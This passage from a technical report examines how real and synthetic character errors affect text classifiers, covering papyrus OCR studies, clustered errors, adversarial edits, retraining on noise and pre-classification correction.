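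The gap between real and synthetic noise grew with the error rate. These are the n-gram model's results:

| CER of the papyrus | Papyri | Real score minus synthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5% | 10 | −0.02 |
| 5–10% | 22 | +0.06 |
| 10–20% | 68 | +0.12 |
| 20–50% | 120 | +0.52 |

In the noisiest group, the model kept 93% of its clean score on real output and 34% on the copies with random substitutions. Below a 10% character error rate, the differences are within the margin of error.

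Other tasks showed a similar but weaker pattern. Real errors raised the best dating model's average error by 27 years, and synthetic errors raised it by 62. In separating documents from literature, only the n-gram model did clearly better on real output (0.936 against 0.880), while the character network scored about the same on both versions.

Repushko and Chepel conclude that their thresholds are lower bounds for real output, meaning that a classifier should tolerate at least that much real noise. Their data support this for error rates between 10% and 50%. But the thresholds for document type and dating are mostly below 10%, where the study has only 44 papyri in total and could not confirm them.

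The result also rests on a single recogniser, which Repushko and Chepel built themselves. Another system might spread its errors more evenly. The comparison left out lines that Anagnostes missed or read very badly, so the raw output contains more errors than the measured CER suggests. Matching lines more loosely would have raised the overall CER from 23% to 29%, but it would also have begun to pair unrelated lines.

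Repushko and Chepel chose the line detector and the conditions for including papyri after seeing their first results. When they repeated the analysis without these choices, the gap for document type was 0.34, compared with 0.32 in the main analysis. The small gap between documents and literature was no longer clear with the original line detector.

In most studies of typed text, synthetic errors do more harm than real ones, but the comparisons are looser. Sperduti and Moreo report that real noise harmed Agarwal and colleagues' classifiers less than synthetic misspellings did, though the two kinds of noise were in different collections of texts. They also describe a 2021 experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, in which people retyped questions and could not correct their mistakes. On average, synthetic errors lowered the accuracy of question-answering systems slightly more than these real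 errors did.

### Why clustered errors do less harm

In the recogniser's output, three quarters of the errors were next to another error, and a quarter were in runs of five or more. In the synthetic copies, no two errors were next to each other.

Clustering matters because a classifier relies on intact strings. A line of 60 letters contains 57 strings of four consecutive letters. Six wrong letters spread far apart damage 24 of those strings, four each, and leave 33 intact. If the same six letters are in one run, they damage only nine strings and leave 48 intact.

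The papyri show the same effect. In the real output, 60% of the four-letter strings survived, compared with 37% in the copies. With an overall CER of 22.4%, the survival formula predicts (1 − 0.224)⁴, or 36%, for the copies. In the real output, 14% of lines had no errors, compared with 6% in the copies.

Repushko and Chepel tested the arrangement of errors directly on their main collection, keeping the number of edits fixed and changing only their type or position. The table shows how the n-gram model sorted documents by document type.

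| Errors | Macro-F1 at 20% CER | c90 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only, scattered | 0.587 | 12.5% |
| Usual mix (3:1:1), scattered | 0.678 | 12.5% |
| Usual mix, some lines much noisier than others | 0.691 | 12.5% |
| Equal numbers of each edit, scattered | 0.735 | 15% |
| Usual mix, substitutions in runs of two to four | 0.828 | 17.5% |

Grouping the substitutions into short bursts raised macro-F1 by 0.15 at 20% CER. At 30% CER, the score was 0.525 with bursts and 0.163 without. Of the five arrangements, pure random substitution, the one used in the test defined earlier, reduced macro-F1 the most.

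Bursts still don't fully reproduce real output. With bursts, the n-gram model kept 80% of its clean score at 25% CER and 58% at 30%, but it kept 93% on real output with a median CER of 28%. This comparison is only approximate because the two experiments used different papyri. Longer runs probably explain part of the remaining gap.

Real output also had a larger share of deletions, which made up 35% of its edits compared with 20% in the copies. Its errors clustered beside gaps in the papyrus, where text was already missing. The ten most frequent confusions accounted for only 12% of the real substitutions, so a simulator that only swapped look-alike letters would have missed most of the real error pattern.

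### Amount of noise or kind of noise

Náplava and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. They used the corrected texts to estimate how often each group of writers makes each type of error, including spelling, capitalization, word endings, punctuation and word order. They then added errors to clean text in those proportions, scaled the total up to 30% of tokens, and repeated every test with five seeds.

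Performance on grammatical analysis, finding names and translation fell roughly in a straight line as the share of edited tokens rose. The decline was similar for native speakers and learners of Czech, although the two groups make different kinds of errors.

All of these mixes imitate human writing rather than substituting characters uniformly at random, so the result doesn't show that random letters can stand in for human errors. There are exceptions even among human errors. Capital letters matter a great deal for finding names, and lowercasing the whole text reduced F1 from 91.7 to 49.0 in the worst-affected language.

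Much of the disagreement with the papyrus study may come from how the two studies count errors. Náplava and colleagues count edited tokens, so a word with four wrong letters counts once. Repushko and Chepel count wrong letters, and the same number can damage many words or few, depending on how the errors cluster within words.

The papyrus results allow a rough test of this explanation. The texts have no spaces between words, so the unit here is the four-letter string. Real output with a CER of 22.4% kept 60% of these strings. Random substitutions would keep 60% at a rate of about 12%, because 0.88⁴ is 0.60. In the main experiment, the n-gram model passed the 90% rule at 12.5% CER, and on real output it kept 96% of its clean score. Most of the large gap therefore disappears when real errors and random substitutions damage about the same share of strings.

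The explanation also roughly holds for the noisiest papyri. Above 20% CER, 49% of the strings survived, which corresponds to scattered noise at about 16%. The model's retention on scattered noise was 75% at 20% CER and above 90% at 12.5%, so at 16% it should be between the two. Retention on the real errors was 93%, a little higher than expected, but the interval runs from 85% to 99%.

Tao and colleagues found similar evidence when they replaced a fixed share of characters but varied the length of the runs. The number of token edits was 73% of the clean text's token count when the wrong characters were scattered singly, but 36% when they came in runs of 12. The standard deviation of scores across nine models also fell, from 14.3% to 5.6% of the average score. For a model that reads tokens, the amount of noise therefore depends on how the wrong characters are grouped as well as how many there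 are.

Counting words has a weakness of its own, because it ignores how badly each word is damaged. Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiments, an influential early comparison of real and synthetic errors, show this clearly. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, and replaced every word in their test texts for which they had a recorded error. These are the BLEU scores of a character-based system translating from French to English:

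| Damage to the French text | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5 |
| Real misspellings in about 41% of words | 17.4 |
| One neighbouring-key error in every word | 8.3 |
| All letters shuffled in every word | 1.7 |

Real misspellings look much milder than keyboard errors, but they also affected fewer than half as many words. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both kinds of noise target every word. There, the score with shuffled letters is only a fifth of the score with keyboard errors. The kind of noise evidently matters when it makes words unrecognisable. Human errors usually leave a word close to its correct form, which may be why the mixes that Náplava and colleagues compared did similar harm.

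Training on synthetic errors also does not necessarily help a model handle real ones. When Belinkov and Bisk trained the French system on neighbouring-key errors, it scored 38.9 on text with such errors. On real misspellings it scored only 16.9, slightly less than the system trained on clean text did.

Testers should therefore report both the CER and the share of words altered. Two noisy texts that match on both figures are much more likely to affect a classifier similarly than two that match on only one.

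### Random letters, neighbouring keys and scanning errors

Simulated typing errors are somewhat milder than random characters, but the difference is small at low rates. When Chan and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters, random characters changed GPT-2's output more than characters from neighbouring keys did (0.883 against 0.796, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier). At 5%, a more realistic rate for typing, the figures were 0.544 and 0.514.

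Part of that difference may come from the larger replacement alphabet rather than the keyboard. A test that draws only from lowercase letters might be closer to the keyboard version. At 30% noise, GPT-2's loss per token was almost the same for the two kinds of noise (7.21 and 7.19).

Tao and colleagues compared how much models differ from one another under each kind of noise. The table gives the standard deviation across models as a percentage of the average retained score. The two columns use different measures of output, so figures can be compared only within a column.

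| Noise | Models that turn sentences into vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Neighbouring keys | 11.4% | 5.5% |
| Scanning confusions | 10.2% | 4.6% |
| Swapped neighbours | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Deleted words | 2.2% | 2.0% |

Every kind of character noise separates the models much more than deleting words does. For language models, random characters produce about the same spread between models as simulated typing and scanning errors. Random substitution is therefore a reasonable way to check whether the choice of model matters for text with character errors. But two kinds of noise can produce the same spread and still rank the models differently, as the papyrus results show, so choosing between two particular models requires noise that resembles the real input.

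### Edits chosen to do harm

A good accuracy curve doesn't show that a spam filter can withstand people who are trying to get past it, because the curve shows average accuracy over random substitutions, and accuracy in the worst case can be much lower.

The hotel request from the earlier example has 40 letters. Two of them can be chosen in 780 ways, and each pair can be replaced with other letters in 625 ways, which gives 487,500 damaged versions. Suppose 0.1% of these, or about 490, change the classifier's answer. Random draws with two edits then produce a wrong answer about once in a thousand tries, and the accuracy curve looks nearly perfect. Someone who can find one of the 490 can cause an error every time. Adding more noise seeds makes the average more precise but doesn't bring it closer to the worst case.

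Experiments confirm that targeted edits reduce accuracy more than random ones, although the gap varies a lot. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* deleted either random words or the words that seemed most important to the classifier's decision. The table shows accuracy before and after deleting eight words per document.

| Classifier and texts | Original | Random words | Important words |
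|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, film reviews | 90.1% | 88.0% | 80.8% |
| Bi-LSTM, Yelp reviews | 96.6% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| Bi-LSTM, DBpedia | 99.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| fastText, film reviews | 87.3% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| fastText, DBpedia | 96.7% | 89.2% | 90.1% |

For the Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads the words in order, deleting important words lowered accuracy three to four times as much as deleting random ones. For fastText the two hardly differed, and on DBpedia the random deletions did slightly more harm. FastText may still be vulnerable, because the method for choosing words may have worked poorly on it and a better choice could do more damage.

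Chan and colleagues made a stricter comparison using six language models. They replaced whole tokens at randomly selected positions. In one version, they chose the new tokens to make the model predict the text badly. In the other, they drew new tokens at random for the same positions, so any difference between the versions must come from the choice of replacement.

The chosen replacements did more harm on average than random ones in all six models, both at 5% and at 30% of tokens. GPT-2's output differed from its clean output by 0.25 with chosen tokens and 0.18 with random ones at the 5% rate, and by 0.64 and 0.57 at 30%. Choosing the replacements made a larger relative difference at the lower rate, which an adversary would also prefer because people can still read the text. An adversary who also chose the positions could presumably do more harm.

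The argument about averages also applies to single-letter changes, but the sizes of the gaps don't, because these experiments changed words and tokens. A classifier that must withstand deliberate evasion needs a test designed for that purpose.

### Checking a threshold against real errors

A few hundred real documents are enough to reveal whether a synthetic threshold is badly wrong. The check follows the design of the papyrus study:

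1. Collect a random sample of real input, including the documents that look hopeless, and label it.
2. Have someone produce the correct text of each document by checking it against the original image or, for typed text, by fixing only the slips.
3. Count the edits in each document, and calculate the CER, the share of words altered and the share of edits that touch another edit. Compare these figures across classes and between short and long documents.
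4. Make five matched synthetic copies of each document, with as many random substitutions as the real version has edits.
5. Run every candidate classifier on the clean text, the real text and the copies, and compare both the scores and the rankings.
6. Adjust the threshold by the measured difference, within the range of error rates in the sample.

If a recogniser skipped whole lines, the tester should leave those lines out of both the clean text and the copies, as Repushko and Chepel did, and report how many there were. Otherwise every letter in them would count as an error.

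To see how the adjustment works, suppose the company with the invented classifier also receives handwritten messages and puts 400 of them through a recogniser, which gets 10% of the letters wrong. The classifier is 95% accurate on the clean text, 91% on the recogniser's output and 84% on the matched copies.

On the accuracy curve, random substitution lowers accuracy to 91% at p = 5%. Ten real errors therefore do about as much harm as five random ones, so a synthetic threshold of 5% corresponds to a real CER of about 10%.

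The sample is small, so the company should allow for chance. If the classifier is right on one version and wrong on the other for 10% of the messages, the seven-point gap between real output and copies has a margin of about ±3 points with one copy per message, or slightly less when averaged over five copies. At the cautious end of that range, the gap is four points and accuracy on real output is 88%. The curve reaches 88% at about p = 7%, so ten real errors do as much harm as seven random ones. The adjusted threshold is then 7% instead of 10%.

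If the classifier does worse on the real text than on the copies, the same calculation lowers the threshold. If the two scores are within the margin of error, the company can keep the original threshold. The factor applies only to similar documents from the same source, and only near the error rate at which the company measured it. Among the papyri, the gap was too small to detect below 10% CER and very large above 20%, so a single factor for the whole curve would have been wrong at almost every error rate.

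When the rankings differ, the company should choose the classifier that does better on the real sample, provided the difference between the classifiers on that sample is larger than its margin of error. Otherwise, the company needs more real documents, because additional synthetic copies can't show which classifier is better on real ones.

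## Correcting the input or retraining on noise

A tester whose classifier has a poor accuracy curve can correct the text before classifying it, retrain the classifier on corrupted copies of its training documents, or switch to a model that reads characters or bytes. Each of these usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean text, so it can lower overall accuracy when real input contains few errors.

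### Retraining on corrupted copies

Retraining is the easiest change for a tester who already has a program that corrupts text. The tester corrupts some of the training documents, keeps their labels, and trains the classifier on clean and corrupted documents together. The classifier can then learn to use evidence that remains after corruption and to ignore the odd strings that corruption creates.

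Tao and colleagues report that, at p = 30%, this raised accuracy from 46% to 59% on news topics (the AG News collection) and from 55% to 74% on film reviews (SST-2). These are gains of 13 and 19 percentage points, or relative gains of 28% and 35%. On film reviews, they also report gains of 5 and 6 percentage points at p = 10% and 20%. They describe clean accuracy as preserved on both datasets.

However, the news result comes from the smaller of the two Qwen2.5 models and the review result from the larger. The full results are less favourable. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same training on clean text.

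| Model and task | Clean | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topic | +1 | −3 | +2 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | −3 | −2 | −2 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, news topic | −4 | −5 | −3 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, sentiment | 0 | +1 | +5 | +6 | +19 |

Averaged over the four cases, retraining lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on clean text and by about 2 points at p = 5%. It made almost no difference at 10% and 20%, and raised accuracy by 10.5 points at 30%. A company whose customers type their messages would probably lose accuracy by retraining this way, because typed text rarely has anywhere near 30% wrong letters.

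Fine-tuning a finished model on noisy text can also make it less accurate. When Tao and colleagues did this to the last four layers of trained models, the outputs appeared more stable under noise, but accuracy on actual tasks fell to nearly zero. A learning rate ten times lower preserved clean accuracy but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews. Anyone who retrains a classifier should therefore check its accuracy on clean text as well as its stability.

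### What the curve measures after retraining

The accuracy curve of a classifier trained on clean text shows how well it handles errors it wasn't trained on. If the tester then retrains it on text with random substitutions and repeats the test, the new curve shows how well it has learned to handle random substitution. This is still true if training and testing use different noise seeds, because the same process generates both sets of errors.

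Random character substitution has regularities that a classifier can learn. For example, every word keeps its length, and a classifier that relies on this may do well on the test but still fail when a typist leaves out a letter.

In the first version of the papyrus study, Repushko and Chepel retrained each model on text with the same error rate as the test set. At 30% CER, this raised the n-gram model's macro-F1 for document type from 0.163 to 0.703. They called retraining "the difference between a usable classifier and a useless one" at high error rates, but it brought no benefit below 10% CER.

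A curve like this can still help explain why accuracy fell. A score of 0.703 means the damaged texts still contained much of the evidence for their type, and the original model had failed to use it. On the dating task, retraining removed only about a quarter of the error added by the noise, which suggests the noise had destroyed more of the evidence.

To measure robustness after retraining, the tester needs errors that played no part in it. One solution is to leave a whole type of noise out of the training data, for instance by training on substitutions and testing on deletions. The tester should also set aside a sample of real errors and not use it to choose the type or amount of training noise. For the invented classifier of customer messages, the results might look like this:

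| Test text | Trained on clean text | Retrained with random substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 94% |
| Random substitution, p = 10% | 84% | 91% |
| 10% of letters deleted | 86% | 88% |
| Recogniser output, 10% CER | 91% | 91% |

Retraining recovers 7 of the 11 points lost to random substitution. It gains 2 points on deletions and nothing on the handwritten messages the company receives. Reporting only the results for random substitution would make retraining look like a clear success.

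### Does synthetic training help with real errors?

Published results conflict on whether training on synthetic errors helps translation systems handle real misspellings. Belinkov and Bisk found that it did not, but Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found that it could, in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They changed 40% of the words in their training text, each by one random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. For testing, they inserted real misspellings, collected from Wikipedia edits and corrected essays, into clean text.

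The translation score (BLEU) of the system trained on clean text fell from 34.2 to 12.5 when 39% of the German words were misspelt. The system trained on noise scored 23.3, recovering half of the loss. Training on noise recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech, and changed scores on clean text by less than one point. The gains were much smaller at realistic error rates. When about 2% of the words were misspelt, training on noise raised the German score by 0.2 points and lowered the Czech score by 0.1.

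Karpukhin and colleagues also trained German systems on one kind of error at a time. Deletions raised the score on real misspellings by 4.9 points, insertions by 2.5 and swaps by 1.6, while substitutions lowered it by 0.5. They suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, as many real misspellings do. Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic errors included neither, which may be why their training didn't carry over to real misspellings. Substitutions did help when combined with the other errors, since removing them from the mix lowered the score by 3.1 points. Random substitution is therefore a poor choice as the only training noise, even if it may be a convenient test.

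The same training made no clear difference to translations of Reddit posts. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are not especially common in these posts, which differ from ordinary text mainly in their new words, foreign terms, emoji and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Training on random typos doesn't teach a model to handle these.

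For classification, *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* found gains on real scanning errors. The task was to find figures of speech in sentences from Chinese pupils' essays. More than 20 people copied the test sentences by hand, and two commercial recognisers read photographs of the copies, producing text with noise rates of 3.4% and 6.1%. The researchers used about 40,000 pairs of correct and recognised texts to learn which errors to simulate. Their full method also concentrated training on the examples that noise disturbed most, and penalised the model for giving different outputs on clean and noisy versions of a sentence. The table shows BERT's F1 on the output of the less accurate recogniser.

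| Training | Metaphor | Personification | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 0.838 | 0.777 | 0.659 |
| Random edits | 0.854 | 0.793 | 0.702 |
| Simulated scanning errors | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.719 |
| Simulated errors, full method | 0.871 | 0.817 | 0.753 |

Simulated scanning errors alone were hardly better than random edits, so most of the full method's advantage seems to come from the extra training steps. F1 on clean text also rose by 0.016 to 0.031, which suggests that some of the improvement was unrelated to noise. The test sets are small, with only 48 sentences that contain parallelism. The full method found 35 of them, and the model trained on clean text found 29.

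In the later version of the papyrus study, by contrast, Repushko and Chepel ran their retrained models on real recogniser output, and none did better than the same model trained on clean text. They therefore dropped the retraining results and their earlier advice to train on artificially damaged editions.

| Study | Training noise | Real errors in the test | Effect of noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
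| Karpukhin and colleagues | One random edit in 40% of words | Misspellings in 25–54% of words | Recovered 21–50% of the loss |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | The same | Reddit posts | No clear change |
| *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* | Errors learned from recogniser output | Recogniser output, 6.1% noise | F1 up by 0.03–0.09 |
| Repushko and Chepel | Scattered random edits, mostly substitutions | Recogniser output, median CER 22% | No model improved |

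The arrangement of the errors might explain the papyrus result. The models were trained on scattered errors, while the recogniser's errors mostly came in runs. In the translation study, both the training errors and the real misspellings were mostly small changes to separate words.

Another possible explanation, though only a partial one, is that there was little accuracy to recover. The n-gram model trained on clean text had lost very little on real output when sorting documents by type. But the dating models lost much more, and retraining didn't help them either. The studies differ in language, task and model, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* is the closest to ordinary text classification, and its results suggest that training on even crude noise can help a little when the real error rate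 is low.

Sperduti and Moreo object more generally that training noise tends to over-represent certain errors, can't cover every possible misspelling, and goes out of date as people's writing changes. A classifier retrained on noise therefore needs a fresh sample of real errors from time to time.

### Correcting the text first

A corrector leaves the classifier unchanged, and the same corrector can serve several classifiers. But most correctors also learn from synthetic errors, so they can fail on real ones in the same way.

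*Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) studies Uzbek documents that mix the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Scanning software often confuses letters that look identical in both. A rule-based corrector restored 99.3% of the confused letters in synthetic text but only 7.2% in real scans. A neural corrector trained on random noise raised the character error rate of real scans from 5.8% to 6.2%, while training it on confusions between lookalike letters lowered the rate to 4.9%.

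Their best system reached 3.7%, but it had an advantage because it imitated error proportions measured on the test lines. The choice of noise mattered less in *Efficient Domain Adaptation for Text Line Recognition via Decoupled Language Models* (2026). On handwritten lines, a byte-level corrector reached a CER of 5.65% after training on confusions typical of cursive, and 6.35% after training on random edits.

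The main danger of correction is that it replaces rare but correct words. Nguyen and Chen give the example of a sentence about Alex Trebek, host of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, recovering from a minor heart attack in Los Angeles. One system, which maps similar spellings to a single word, turned the start into "alex think, heart of jeopardy!" and the city into "less angeles". Another, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, replaced the names of the host and the show with a marker for unknown words. Although the original sentence contained no errors, a classifier that sorts news by topic would lose some of its best evidence.

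Nguyen and Chen's own corrector chooses only among words within one edit of the input word, from a vocabulary of 100,000. In tests with artificial errors, 91% of the words in its output matched the clean text, compared with 68% for the system that produced "less angeles". On real typos from software projects, roughly half of its corrections were right (a precision of 0.51).

General-purpose language models can damage correct text even more. In the Uzbek study, Qwen2.5-7B introduced 1,132 new errors, often by rewriting correct codes such as "KMK 2.01.03-19", while the best system introduced 84. Ochilov and colleagues limited this by rejecting any correction that changed a line by more than three characters. A tester can count new errors by running the corrector on clean text and checking every word it changes, especially names, product codes and technical terms.

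### Which works better?

Náplava and colleagues compared correcting the input with training on noise, using errors modelled on people's real mistakes. Correction worked better for grammatical analysis and for finding names, while noise training worked better for translation. They attribute the difference to training data and model capacity. A model with few labelled examples struggles to learn its task and the errors at the same time. A large model with plenty of data can learn both, and it avoids the false corrections that a separate program would introduce.

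They confirmed the translation result on 2,223 real sentences that Czech users had typed into an online service. These are the BLEU scores:

| System | Original sentences | Sentences corrected by people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction first | 44.1 | 50.4 |

Noise training recovered about half of the 7.6 points lost to users' errors, and automatic correction recovered about a tenth. On the sentences that people had already corrected, both methods lowered the score by about half a point.

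In their tests with simulated errors, both approaches began to help somewhere below 5% of tokens edited, depending on the task. For five-letter words, 5% corresponds to p of about 1%, close to the error rate of the native students' essays described earlier, so well-written text may need neither approach. When Náplava and colleagues varied the amount of training noise for grammatical analysis, the best results came from a level close to that of the real text, so it is useful to measure the real error rate before retraining.

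Many text classifiers are trained on only a few thousand labelled examples, which would favour correction. Nguyen and Chen's results on six sentence classification tasks agree with this. BERT was more accurate with their corrector than after extra training on misspelt examples. But they were testing their own method. The misspellings were also chosen to mislead the classifier, so the comparison may not hold for ordinary typos.

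Tao and colleagues expect correction to help most in search systems that compare sentence vectors. When they replaced 10% of the characters in queries for scientific papers, nine such models kept only 56–77% of their score on the unaltered queries.

### Changing the model

Switching to a model that reads characters or bytes avoids token fragmentation, but it is the most disruptive choice because the tester has to train and check a new classifier. It can also lower the score on clean text. The score fell by 0.9 BLEU points in Heigold and colleagues' translation experiment, and was 4 percentage points below the average model's in *TokSuite*.

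Reading characters does not make a model robust by itself either. Karpukhin and colleagues' translation systems all read characters, yet the German one lost almost two thirds of its score to real misspellings when trained only on clean text. On the real papyrus output, the byte-level classifier also did worse than the n-gram model at sorting documents by type. Before replacing a classifier, it is therefore worth comparing the candidate with the old classifier, with and without a corrector, on a few hundred real documents.
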